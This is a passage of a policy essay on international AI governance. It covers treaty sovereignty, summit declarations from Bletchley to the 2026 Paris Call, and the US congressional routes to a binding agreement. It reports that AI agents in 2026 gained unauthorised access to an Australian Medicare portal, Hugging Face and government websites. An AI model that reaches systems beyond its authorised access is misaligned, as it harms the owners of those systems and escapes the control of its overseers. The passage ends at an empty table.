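The case is an awkward example of free consent, however, because Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power under threat of renewed war. The German judge, Walther Schücking (1923), dissented, citing legal writers who held that when a treaty gives outsiders a right over a state's territory, courts should read it so as to limit that state's sovereignty as little as possible. The majority agreed that a court could read doubtful wording narrowly, but not against its plain meaning. Inspectors in a data centre would have a right of this kind, so a government worried about inspections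 has good reason to insist that the treaty list which buildings inspectors may enter and what they may see.

The Court also had no reason to consider Rabkin's objection about accountability to voters, which can apply to a perfectly lawful treaty.

### Sovereignty as membership

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American scholars who had served in government, made the second argument in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They thought almost no state could still get what it wanted alone, because its trade, security and environment depended too much on other states. For them, sovereignty had come to mean being a member in good standing of the agreements and organisations through which states manage these problems. A state that stays out is not bound by the rules, but it has no part in writing them and may be affected by them anyway.

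Spain's claim in February 2026 that no state can govern AI alone applies the same idea. The claim is most convincing for countries without large AI companies, because those countries have little control over the technology to lose. It is less convincing for the United States, which can regulate the leading developers directly. But American law does not stop a laboratory in another country from publishing a dangerous model's weights. Even if Washington banned the model at home, people abroad could still use it against Americans.

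Chayes and Chayes, however, changed the meaning of "sovereignty". A state that joins an agreement still gives up some Westphalian sovereignty. It gains influence, but Bolton could fairly answer that this influence belongs to diplomats, while the lost authority belonged to voters.

### The incidents of 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research team used an AI agent to look into public spending on medicines. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It opened public and non-public files there and wrote files to an internal server. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described these events in *Press conference* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks later, in an email to a public mailbox. The agency that runs the portal took another five days to alert the national cybersecurity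 centre.

Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The loss of control was more serious. Australia learned that a foreign company's software had entered a government system only because the company disclosed it, and Albanese had to complain to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Days later, after news of more intrusions into government websites, Albanese said that they reinforced the need for global standards (The Queenslander's *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing*, 2026).

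OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave these dates in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), where he called Hugging Face a Franco-American platform and cited unauthorised intrusions by Anthropic's models. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident. The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence about borders than the Australian case, because the company is based in New York and American law could deal with most of what happened. But developers in many countries share models through the platform, and their governments had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents.

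Both incidents support some international rules much better than others. The training-run agreement would probably have prevented neither, since it lets a developer train any model that it declares and does not cover what the model does afterwards. A duty to report incidents quickly, to a contact that each government names in advance, would have helped Australia more and required it to give up almost no sovereignty. However, no treaty can make a company report an incident it has not noticed. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it notified Australian officials after discovering the activity.

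### The appeals at the United Nations

France used its presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 to convene a meeting on AI on 23 September. It had to show that AI fell within the Council's remit. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that the international community "must now regulate AI", ABC News reported. He urged states to write the rules together within the UN, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026).

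Yoshua Bengio of the UN's scientific Panel stated the argument from interdependence most directly. He warned of AI that operates outside human control, a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). The speakers' remedies differed a good deal in how much authority they would move:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. He also called for licensing of the most advanced AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
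- Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share newly found weaknesses.
- Amodei wanted agreements narrow enough for every country to support, with ways for states to verify one another's compliance.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes these requests, most of which belong on the reporting and common-standards steps of the ladder of delegation. National regulators could issue the licences Bengio asked for. The verification Amodei asked for might need inspectors. Roytburg noted that Amodei had already published an essay on 12 September asking for independent evaluators to have complete access to the leading laboratories. A government can accept evaluators invited by a company much more easily than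 evaluators sent under a treaty.

Altman and Amodei know better than almost anyone what their models can do, so governments should take their warnings seriously, but the two men have no special knowledge of which level of government should act on those warnings. Shang and Tan reported that Kratsios rejected any new global structure and that Russia's deputy ambassador also said states should decide on controls at the national level.

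Secretary-General Guterres has asked for more than the company heads did. On 22 September he told the General Assembly that states should work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Two months later he urged them to create a global framework within a year (Euronews, *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial*, 2026). On 24 November he told the Security Council that this would involve common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, and the safeguards needed to address those risks.

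Guterres also wanted governments to use the scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to build this cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This partly supports the American worry about drift, since he hopes two bodies without regulatory powers will help produce something stronger. But he said so openly, and a new treaty would bind only the governments that accepted it.

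His comparison with other industries gives less support to the case for a strong global body. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, but governments did this mostly through national regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards for air travel, while national authorities certify the aircraft, and a country that cannot follow a standard may notify the organisation that its practice differs.

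### Whether interdependence requires a central authority

Opponents can accept the argument so far and still reject a global regulator. States that depend on one another need to coordinate, but they often do so without anyone in charge. For example, once countries agree on a format for incident reports, they gain nothing by using a different one, so nobody has to enforce it.

Limits on development are harder, because each side may gain by breaking them. Suppose that two rival countries each choose between testing powerful models carefully and rushing them out, with these invented payoffs:

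| | The other country takes care | The other country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take care** | 3 | 0 |
| **Rush** | 4 | 1 |

Each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both took care. Suppose they promise to take care, and a country that cheats has a probability *p* of being caught in time for the other to rush too. Cheating is worth 1 if it is caught in time and 4 otherwise, so its average value is 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the promise is worth 3, which is more than cheating if *p* is above one third.

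In this example, the two countries need a reliable way to detect cheating and the freedom to retaliate, but not an authority above them. Rabkin described treaties in much the same way. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's missile sites without a world body directing them.

Supporters of stronger institutions can reply that the stakes in AI may be much higher. If the payoff from rushing alone were 9, the chance of detection would have to be above three quarters. If a lead of a few months were enough to win for good, retaliation would come too late, and a state might want large projects approved before they began. Chayes and Chayes argued that states mostly keep their treaties and that help and persuasion usually work better than sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered in 1996 that compliance looks good largely because most treaties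 require little that states would not have done anyway. A demanding AI treaty would need better enforcement than the compliance record suggests.

Even so, this is an argument for strong verification and perhaps for approval in advance. It does not show that the same body should also write the rules. A treaty could set the limits, let inspectors check compliance, and leave any changes to the governments that signed it.

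### Liability law and bilateral deals

Countries can also use national law to deal with foreign AI. Australia needs no other country's permission to apply its law to a company that causes harm there, and a company that wants Australian customers has good reason to obey. Albanese's taskforce is examining whether the agent's access involved an offence and whether the law needs to change.

Liability law works best for modest harms with a known cause. A court can act only if someone discovers what happened, and it has little power over a developer with no business or property in the country. Liability also deters less as the possible damage grows. Imagine a company worth $1 trillion whose product has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance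 would narrow the gap, though insurers have limited funds too. A government would want to prevent a disaster on that scale, and if the developer is abroad, it would need help from the developer's government.

That help could come from a bilateral deal, as it once did for the United States. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged land in Washington State. The two governments sent the dispute to arbitration, and the tribunal awarded damages against Canada and ordered controls on the smelter. It held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another.

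The Trail fumes came from one smelter near one border, whereas AI agents can reach many countries at once, and their victims may not know whose agents they are. Bilateral deals are a serious alternative to shared rules for now, because few countries have leading AI developers. Australia, for example, could cover both OpenAI and Anthropic through one agreement with Washington. Such deals would become less adequate as more countries learned to build similar systems, and linking every pair of the UN's 193 members would take 18,528 agreements. Bilateral deals also favour countries with something to trade. Australia is a close military ally of the United States, while Kenya or Uruguay would have less to offer in return for the same protection. That gives them a reason to prefer rules they can negotiate as part of a large group.

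## What the objections changed in summit declarations

The AI summit declarations are the widest agreements on AI that governments have reached outside the UN. None is binding, so a government that signs one keeps all its legal authority. The United States nevertheless refused to sign in Paris in February 2025, then signed in New Delhi a year later. If sovereignty objections have weakened international AI governance, the declarations' wording and lists of signatories should show some sign of it. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France arranged outside the summit series in November 2026, is a useful comparison because neither the United States nor China signed it.

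### The five texts

| | Signatories | US, UK, China | Severe risks | What the signatories promised | Sovereignty or voluntariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three signed | Possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models | Joint research, national policies based on risk | National approaches may differ |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | US and UK signed, China did not | Help with chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human control | Work on shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Companies made separate, voluntary promises |
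| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Only China signed | None specifically | Continued work on information integrity and transparency | Earlier safety commitments described as voluntary |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 to 91, depending on the count | All three signed | None specifically | Sharing of tools, research and examples | Respect for national sovereignty; initiatives voluntary |
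| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies at first; 9 and 9 a day later | Only the UK signed, after the first day | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control | Common evaluation methods, incident alerts, shutdown mechanisms | National authorities set or recognise the safety standards |

At Bletchley, governments gave a clear warning but promised little. They agreed to support research and develop policies at home, and accepted that these policies could differ with national circumstances and law. The first declaration therefore deferred to national choice more than a year before Trump returned to office.

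The Seoul summit came closest to agreeing on limits. Ministers named specific dangerous abilities and said they would work with companies on the thresholds at which a model's risks would become too severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, separately promised to publish their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. According to TVC News, governments and companies agreed to use the Paris summit to define red lines that would require international action.

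In the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, governments praised the two earlier summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, a much milder subject than biological weapons. Most of the rest of the statement concerned access, jobs, competition and energy use. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) mentions one practical result, an observatory under the International Energy Agency to study AI's energy use.

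In New Delhi, governments arranged their declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, such as democratising AI resources and making AI secure and trustworthy. CeSIA, a French think tank on AI risks, titled its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), which is a fair summary because the declaration consists of shared aims and voluntary projects.

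The published counts of New Delhi's signatories seem to differ because some include international organisations or governments that joined later. The lowest, 86, covers only the countries that had endorsed the text when the summit closed. India's first figure of 88 also included two international organisations, one of them the EU. The count of 91 countries and organisations includes governments that joined afterwards, which would bring the number of countries to 89. Similarly, BusinessCloud reported that 60 countries had signed the 2025 Paris statement, probably by adding the EU and the African Union Commission to the 58 states.

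### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

News reports often mentioned the two refusals together, but the governments had different reasons.

The American reasons are harder to establish. The United States did not immediately explain why it had not signed, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech that day, but the Paris statement did not regulate anything.

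*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, offers some indirect evidence of what the objections changed. He cites a Times report that the United States had stipulated that the summit statement should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. He adds that many people attribute the US refusal to sign to the language on diversity and inclusion, though he calls this speculation.

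If the Times was right, the United States got only one of the three things it wanted. The final text does not discuss existential risk, but it lists making AI sustainable "for people and the planet" among its priorities. The signatories also said they looked forward to a forum on AI ethics co-hosted by UNESCO, a UN agency. They called for a global dialogue on governance and warned against market concentration, a warning that an American government could easily read as criticism of American companies.

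Only the objection to the UN clearly concerns who should govern AI. The objections to climate and diversity language concern what the governments said, and the administration would probably have disliked the same words in a national document. Sovereignty may have contributed to the American refusal, but the evidence does not show that it was the main reason.

A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain had refused to sign because the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. This suggests that Britain wanted the text to be more specific about global governance. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* shortened the explanation to concerns about national security and "global governance", which makes Britain sound as if it shared the American dislike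 of global governance.

Britain may have had other motives. BusinessCloud reported that the government also said the text did not reflect its policies "on opportunity and security", and that the Labour government had dropped its predecessor's cautious approach to AI. Britain also wanted American investment and good relations with Trump, which gave it a reason not to sign a text that Washington had rejected. But Reuters reported that Britain was joining other initiatives at the summit, so it was not avoiding international cooperation on AI in general.

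Britain's later conduct fits the explanation it gave. In November 2026 it signed the Paris Call, which covers security and the testing of advanced models in much more detail than the 2025 statement did. This supports the explanation only modestly, because by then Britain had a different prime minister, Andy Burnham, and AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems.

### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

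The United States voted against the members of the UN's scientific Panel about nine days before it endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It signed the declaration after Kratsios told other governments at the summit that AI governance must be local and that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

The two positions are compatible if "global governance" means giving authority to an international body. The New Delhi declaration involved the lowest level of delegation. It created no institution that could later reach conclusions or set rules that Washington disliked. The Panel, by contrast, will publish a report every year, and the United States cannot control its findings. Governments in New Delhi also called their projects voluntary and spoke of respecting national sovereignty, so the United States could sign without contradicting Kratsios.

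But the Paris statement was just as non-binding and the United States refused to sign it, so the content must have mattered too. In New Delhi, governments put economic growth, access to AI and its use in science first, which fitted the American wish to sell AI to the world. They treated safety mostly as building secure products that people would trust, and gave industry's voluntary measures a role. Kratsios had said much the same about trust in his speech.

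The host may also have mattered. The administration was courting India as a customer and a partner in AI supply chains, and India joined Pax Silica during the summit. Refusing to sign would have embarrassed the Indian government for no practical gain. France had less to offer in 2025, and Vance had gone to Paris partly to complain about European regulation.

The signature shows that the administration does not object to every multilateral text on AI. It also shows how little such a text can contain if the United States, China and more than 80 other countries are all going to sign it.

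### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron chaired the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, and many participants joined by video. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also supported the call, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

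The Canadian announcement said the declaration remained open and the list was being updated. By the next day, the list in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine states. Sakana AI no longer appeared, which left nine companies, and the ministry gave no reason for its absence.

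*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the US government's refusal did not stop American companies from making voluntary commitments to foreign governments.

The signatories made promises in three areas:

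- **Evaluation.** They will set up a common framework for testing the most advanced models and managing their risks, and publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and their known risks. They will also maintain ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.
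- **Warnings.** Governments, researchers and companies will share information about serious incidents, and explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

The promise about incidents is close to what Australia lacked when OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell it about the Medicare break-in, though it would have been more useful with a time limit. The promise about shutdown goes further than anything governments put in the New Delhi declaration, and it covers models not yet released.

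CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is justified. The signatories called for "tangible and immediate results" but set no deadlines. The call does not require developers to stop at any particular level of capability, declare training runs or admit inspectors. They need only support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and nobody outside the company is responsible for deciding when it is appropriate.

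In their strictest promise, the signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only those that competent national authorities have established or recognised. This protects national control, since no international body can add to the standards, but it also makes the promise only as demanding as the national standards. The United States, where the best-known signatory companies are based, has few binding standards for advanced models.

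The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both list verification among the areas where participants agreed that results were urgent, while the published Canadian version omits it. The difference has no practical effect, because the sentence describes a consensus rather than a commitment. But verification is the part of an AI agreement most likely to require access to another country's data centres, so it would be useful to know whether someone removed the word deliberately or Canada published an earlier draft.

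### How much sovereignty objections explain

American obstruction does not fully explain why the summit declarations changed, although the timing suggests it. Governments warned of catastrophe in 2023 and promised thresholds in 2024. The next two declarations, both issued after Trump took office, dropped the warnings and the thresholds.

France changed the direction of the summits before Trump was re-elected in November 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that when France was awarded the next full summit, it renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the focus to include innovation and economic opportunity. Governments were already using the new name in Seoul that May, and the Seoul declaration listed innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety.

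The French also had economic reasons to talk about opportunity. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion fund for Europe. Speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards, and researchers presented work on new security threats in hotels around the city because it had no place in the main programme. The United States did not need to force this emphasis on opportunity on its hosts. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* also points out that the EU was backing away from its strictest proposals at about this time.

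Another cause was the growing number of participants. Computer Weekly reported that critics had faulted both Bletchley and Seoul for a lack of inclusivity. The later hosts invited many more countries, most of which had no advanced AI companies and cared more about getting access to the technology than about controlling it. Getting 90 countries to sign a specific warning is harder than getting 29 to sign one. With only five declarations to compare, the link between more participants and more general language could be a coincidence, but the larger number of participants would have pushed the declarations in that direction under any American president.

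Governments had already avoided binding rules at Bletchley and Seoul, so the objections did not turn binding rules into voluntary ones. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued that the Paris summit should have turned the earlier commitments into requirements for companies to run safety tests and share the results, according to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, but nobody had agreed to do that. Governments did lose the chance in Paris to negotiate the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

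The Paris Call provides a rough test of what happens when the United States does not sign. The same host and president who had kept severe risks out of the 2025 statement put loss of control and weapons of mass destruction into this one. American objections may have been holding governments back, but the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had made the danger much harder to dismiss, which could explain the change on its own. Bessent's presence also complicates the test, because the drafters may have softened the text in the hope that he would sign.

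American hostility to global governance can't be the only reason these texts are weak. The Paris Call had no American or Chinese signature, yet it moved no authority to an international body. Nine governments that took the risks seriously still left the standards to national authorities. France, Canada and the others apparently had their own reasons to keep control, or the companies whose signatures they wanted did.

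The American objections most clearly affected who signed. The United States did not sign the Paris statement, and its refusal made it easier for Britain to stay out. If the Times report is accurate, the Americans also raised a real sovereignty objection by trying to remove the UN from that statement, but they failed. It is uncertain whether they got existential risk removed. The draft that leaked on the first morning of the summit already mentioned the aims of Bletchley only in passing. The French may have written it that way by choice, or because American diplomats had already told them what Washington would not accept.

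The reference to national sovereignty in the New Delhi declaration is just as hard to attribute. It would have suited the United States, but also China and India, which have long asked for the same thing for their own reasons. Earlier drafts with each government's comments would show which government added it.

Some changes that look like concessions had little effect on the actual work. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting hosted by the United States. The Paris Call refers to it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The name no longer includes "Safety", and neither does the American institute's. But the signatories still expect the network to make evaluation methods and results easier to compare across countries, which was a large part of its purpose.

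Neither the New Delhi declaration nor the Paris Call contains the thresholds discussed in Seoul. Britain may be best placed to revive them. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, says Burnham wants to advance international AI standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The United States is a G20 member, so unless American policy changes first, Britain will have to choose between a text that Washington can sign and one that sets limits.

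## How the United States could join a binding AI agreement

None of the five summit texts was binding, so an American president could have signed any of them without asking Congress. A binding agreement usually needs votes in Congress at some point, and how many depends on the legal route the president takes.

### The routes and the votes they need

The only route the Constitution mentions is a treaty, which Article II lets the president make with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president decides afterwards whether to ratify.

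American lawyers use "treaty" only for agreements of this kind. Presidents make most other international agreements as executive agreements, which are equally binding on the country under international law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*, treaties have made up less than 7% of American international agreements since the Second World War era.

Congress can approve an executive agreement by passing an ordinary law. This takes a majority in each house and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Congress has handled most large trade deals this way.

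Congress can also authorise agreements on a subject in advance, so the president needs no new vote. The ALI Adviser traces this practice to a 1792 law on postal agreements. An existing treaty can also authorise later agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that the State Department has cited the chemical weapons ban and its implementing statute as authority for agreements with the ban's inspectorate on evaluating laboratories.

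A sole executive agreement rests only on the president's own constitutional powers and needs no vote. Recent examples include a security agreement with Ukraine and one with Italy on protecting classified information. The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements that settled claims against foreign governments, but has said little about how far the power extends beyond that. Congress sometimes objects, as it did over a 2023 deal with Taiwan, which the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* lists among several that presidents made without advance approval. Congress supported the deal's contents but rejected the Biden administration's view that it needed no congressional approval, and passed a law setting conditions for it and later deals with Taiwan.

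A non-binding political commitment needs no vote either. A 2022 reform requires the State Department to report the important ones to Congress, but exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The US military could therefore reach an understanding about AI with another country's military without Congress ever seeing it. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that even where the law required reporting, the State Department was late for nearly a third of 311 agreements and non-binding instruments. Anyone who shares Bolton's worry about decisions being made beyond voters' control therefore has the most reason to object to the routes that are easiest for a president.

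In *Treaties' End* (2008), the law professor Oona Hathaway argued that both houses of Congress, instead of the Senate alone, should approve nearly all international agreements. She counted 375 treaties between 1980 and 2000, and more than 2,700 agreements made with congressional authority. Congress did not vote on the text of many of these agreements, which relied on broad laws it had passed years earlier. Hathaway found that trade agreements had moved to the two-house route while human rights and most arms control agreements stayed with the Senate, and she attributed this more to historical accident than to constitutional principle. Her democratic argument is strong, because the 34 senators from the 17 smallest states could in principle block any treaty while representing about 7% of Americans.

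AI falls on both sides of Hathaway's divide because it is a commercial product with military uses. A 1961 arms control law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the government can commit the country to limiting its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. President Nixon used an act of Congress in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. An agreement capping military AI could probably take the same route, but a president who made one alone would risk breaking the 1961 law.

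### The Senate after the November 2026 elections

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to a report published once the last race was called (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). By 4 December they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races not yet called (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*).

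If every Democrat supported an AI agreement and every senator voted, the agreement would need the votes of 11 Republican senators to pass as a treaty. A law approving the same agreement would need only four Republican senators to end debate, and House Democrats could pass it without Republican votes. Senate Democrats could remove the need for those four votes by abolishing the 60-vote rule for legislation, but the party is divided over doing so (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*).

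Congress could also agree in advance to a quick vote on whatever the president negotiated. For trade deals, it has often set objectives and promised fast-track approval if the president meets them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). A simple majority can then approve the deal because debate is limited. The law that creates the fast track is still subject to the Senate's 60-vote rule, so the hard vote comes earlier, before anyone knows what the other countries will accept.

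All these figures apply only if the president wants the agreement. Trump will be in office until January 2029, and only the president can complete the last step of joining. Congress could pass an AI law over his veto with two thirds of each house, which in the House means 290 votes, including up to 30 Republicans. Such a law could require American companies to declare their training runs, but it could not ratify the agreement. The Justice Department also contends that Congress may not order a president to negotiate.

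Before 2029, then, any binding agreement would have to be one Trump wanted, perhaps a narrow deal with China. His support would make it much easier to find Republican votes. A later Democratic president would find it difficult but not impossible to win over 11 Republicans, since 13 voted for Barack Obama's nuclear arms treaty with Russia in 2010. Republicans in Congress have also defied the White House over AI. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries, over the objections of the White House's AI adviser, Lawfare reported. But those members were voting to keep technology from China, and they might oppose letting Chinese inspectors into Texas.

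### Why joining may not change American law

An agreement can bind the United States under international law without binding anyone inside the country. The leading case, *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), involved the same consular treaty Bolton complained about. Texas police had arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, without telling him he could contact his consulate, and a jury sentenced him to death. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then told state courts to comply.

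The Supreme Court held that neither the international ruling nor Bush's order was law that Texas had to obey. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the justices read this as a promise of future action by the political branches. Congress had passed no law to carry out that promise. Texas executed Medellín that August, although international law still required the United States to review his case.

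A treaty is self-executing if American courts can apply it without further legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that such a treaty ranks equally with federal statutes, above state laws and below the Constitution. Congress can override it in domestic law by passing a later statute.

The training-run agreement would almost certainly not be self-executing, because its duties fall on governments, not companies. If the Senate approved it and Congress did nothing more, OpenAI could start an undeclared run without breaking American law, but the United States would be violating its promise to the other parties. Similarly, the United States joined the chemical weapons ban in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that made chemical companies cooperate until October 1998.

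A president who chose the treaty route would need 67 senators to approve the treaty, and then both houses to pass the law implementing it, with 60 senators to end debate. If both houses approved the agreement instead, a single bill could approve and implement it. This is a strong practical reason to prefer the two-house route for AI, where most of the conduct to be controlled takes place inside private companies.

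*Medellín* also weakens the fear that a foreign body could give orders directly to Americans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, proposes a technical body that could order a pause in a training run that showed worrying capabilities. An American company could lawfully ignore the order unless Congress had made it enforceable.

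Once Congress acts, however, American courts will enforce the rules, and some hawks think this puts the country at a disadvantage. An article from the defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because Americans would obey the rules at home while the Communist Party made sure that its own side did not. An American whistleblower could indeed report an undeclared training run to a court or a newspaper far more safely than a Chinese one could. But that is a reason to require inspections rather than rely on each country's own courts. Congress could also make the American duties lapse if the president found that China was cheating.

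### What existing powers would cover

The administration already has some power over AI companies. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock and colleagues (2024) concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation, but existing laws could authorise part of it. They ranked defence-production, export-control and emergency powers among the most promising.

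The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for mobilising industry, is the best fit for the duty to declare training runs. Biden based his 2023 reporting order on it, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described. His order also covered data centres able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). A later president could issue a similar order that sets the threshold for training runs at 10²⁵ operations.

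This would be a weak basis for a permanent agreement. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that critics thought Biden had stretched a law meant for acute emergencies, and that a power to collect information would not allow the government to stop a company from releasing a model. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. The Act protects confidential information that companies hand over, so the president might have to determine that keeping a declaration secret would harm the national defence before passing it to an international body.

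Export controls reach further, but only where foreigners are involved. In the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos or Fable (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether the law allows it, because the department had previously said that merely being able to obtain controlled technology does not count as receiving it. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), which left the legal question open.

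These controls would not require an American company to declare a run that its American staff carried out in the United States. They could also hinder inspections, because showing controlled technology to a foreign inspector can count as an export, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department would have to license or exempt the inspectors, which it could do without a new law.

Emergency powers have become less promising since Bullock and colleagues ranked them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the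 majority held that a power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include a power to tax them. The ruling was not about AI, but it makes relying on a general word like "regulate" for a large new power riskier. A 2026 analysis in Lawfare examined whether a president could compel companies to have their models vetted, and quickly dismissed the emergency law as a basis.

The Supreme Court also held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides questions of vast economic and political significance. Compulsory inspection of every large AI data centre would very likely count as such a question, and no existing statute clearly allows it. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

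Companies can agree to measures that the government cannot impose. Bullock and colleagues also listed conditions on federal funding, and the government could require declarations and visits in its contracts with AI companies. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models in August 2026 but did not publish it. A president could base an international promise on such cooperation, but the cooperation would last only as long as the companies were willing.

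### The training-run agreement on each route

The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and that the 60-vote rule stays in place.

| Route | Votes in Congress | Declaring runs above 10²⁵ operations | Admitting inspectors | Letting a technical body lower the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
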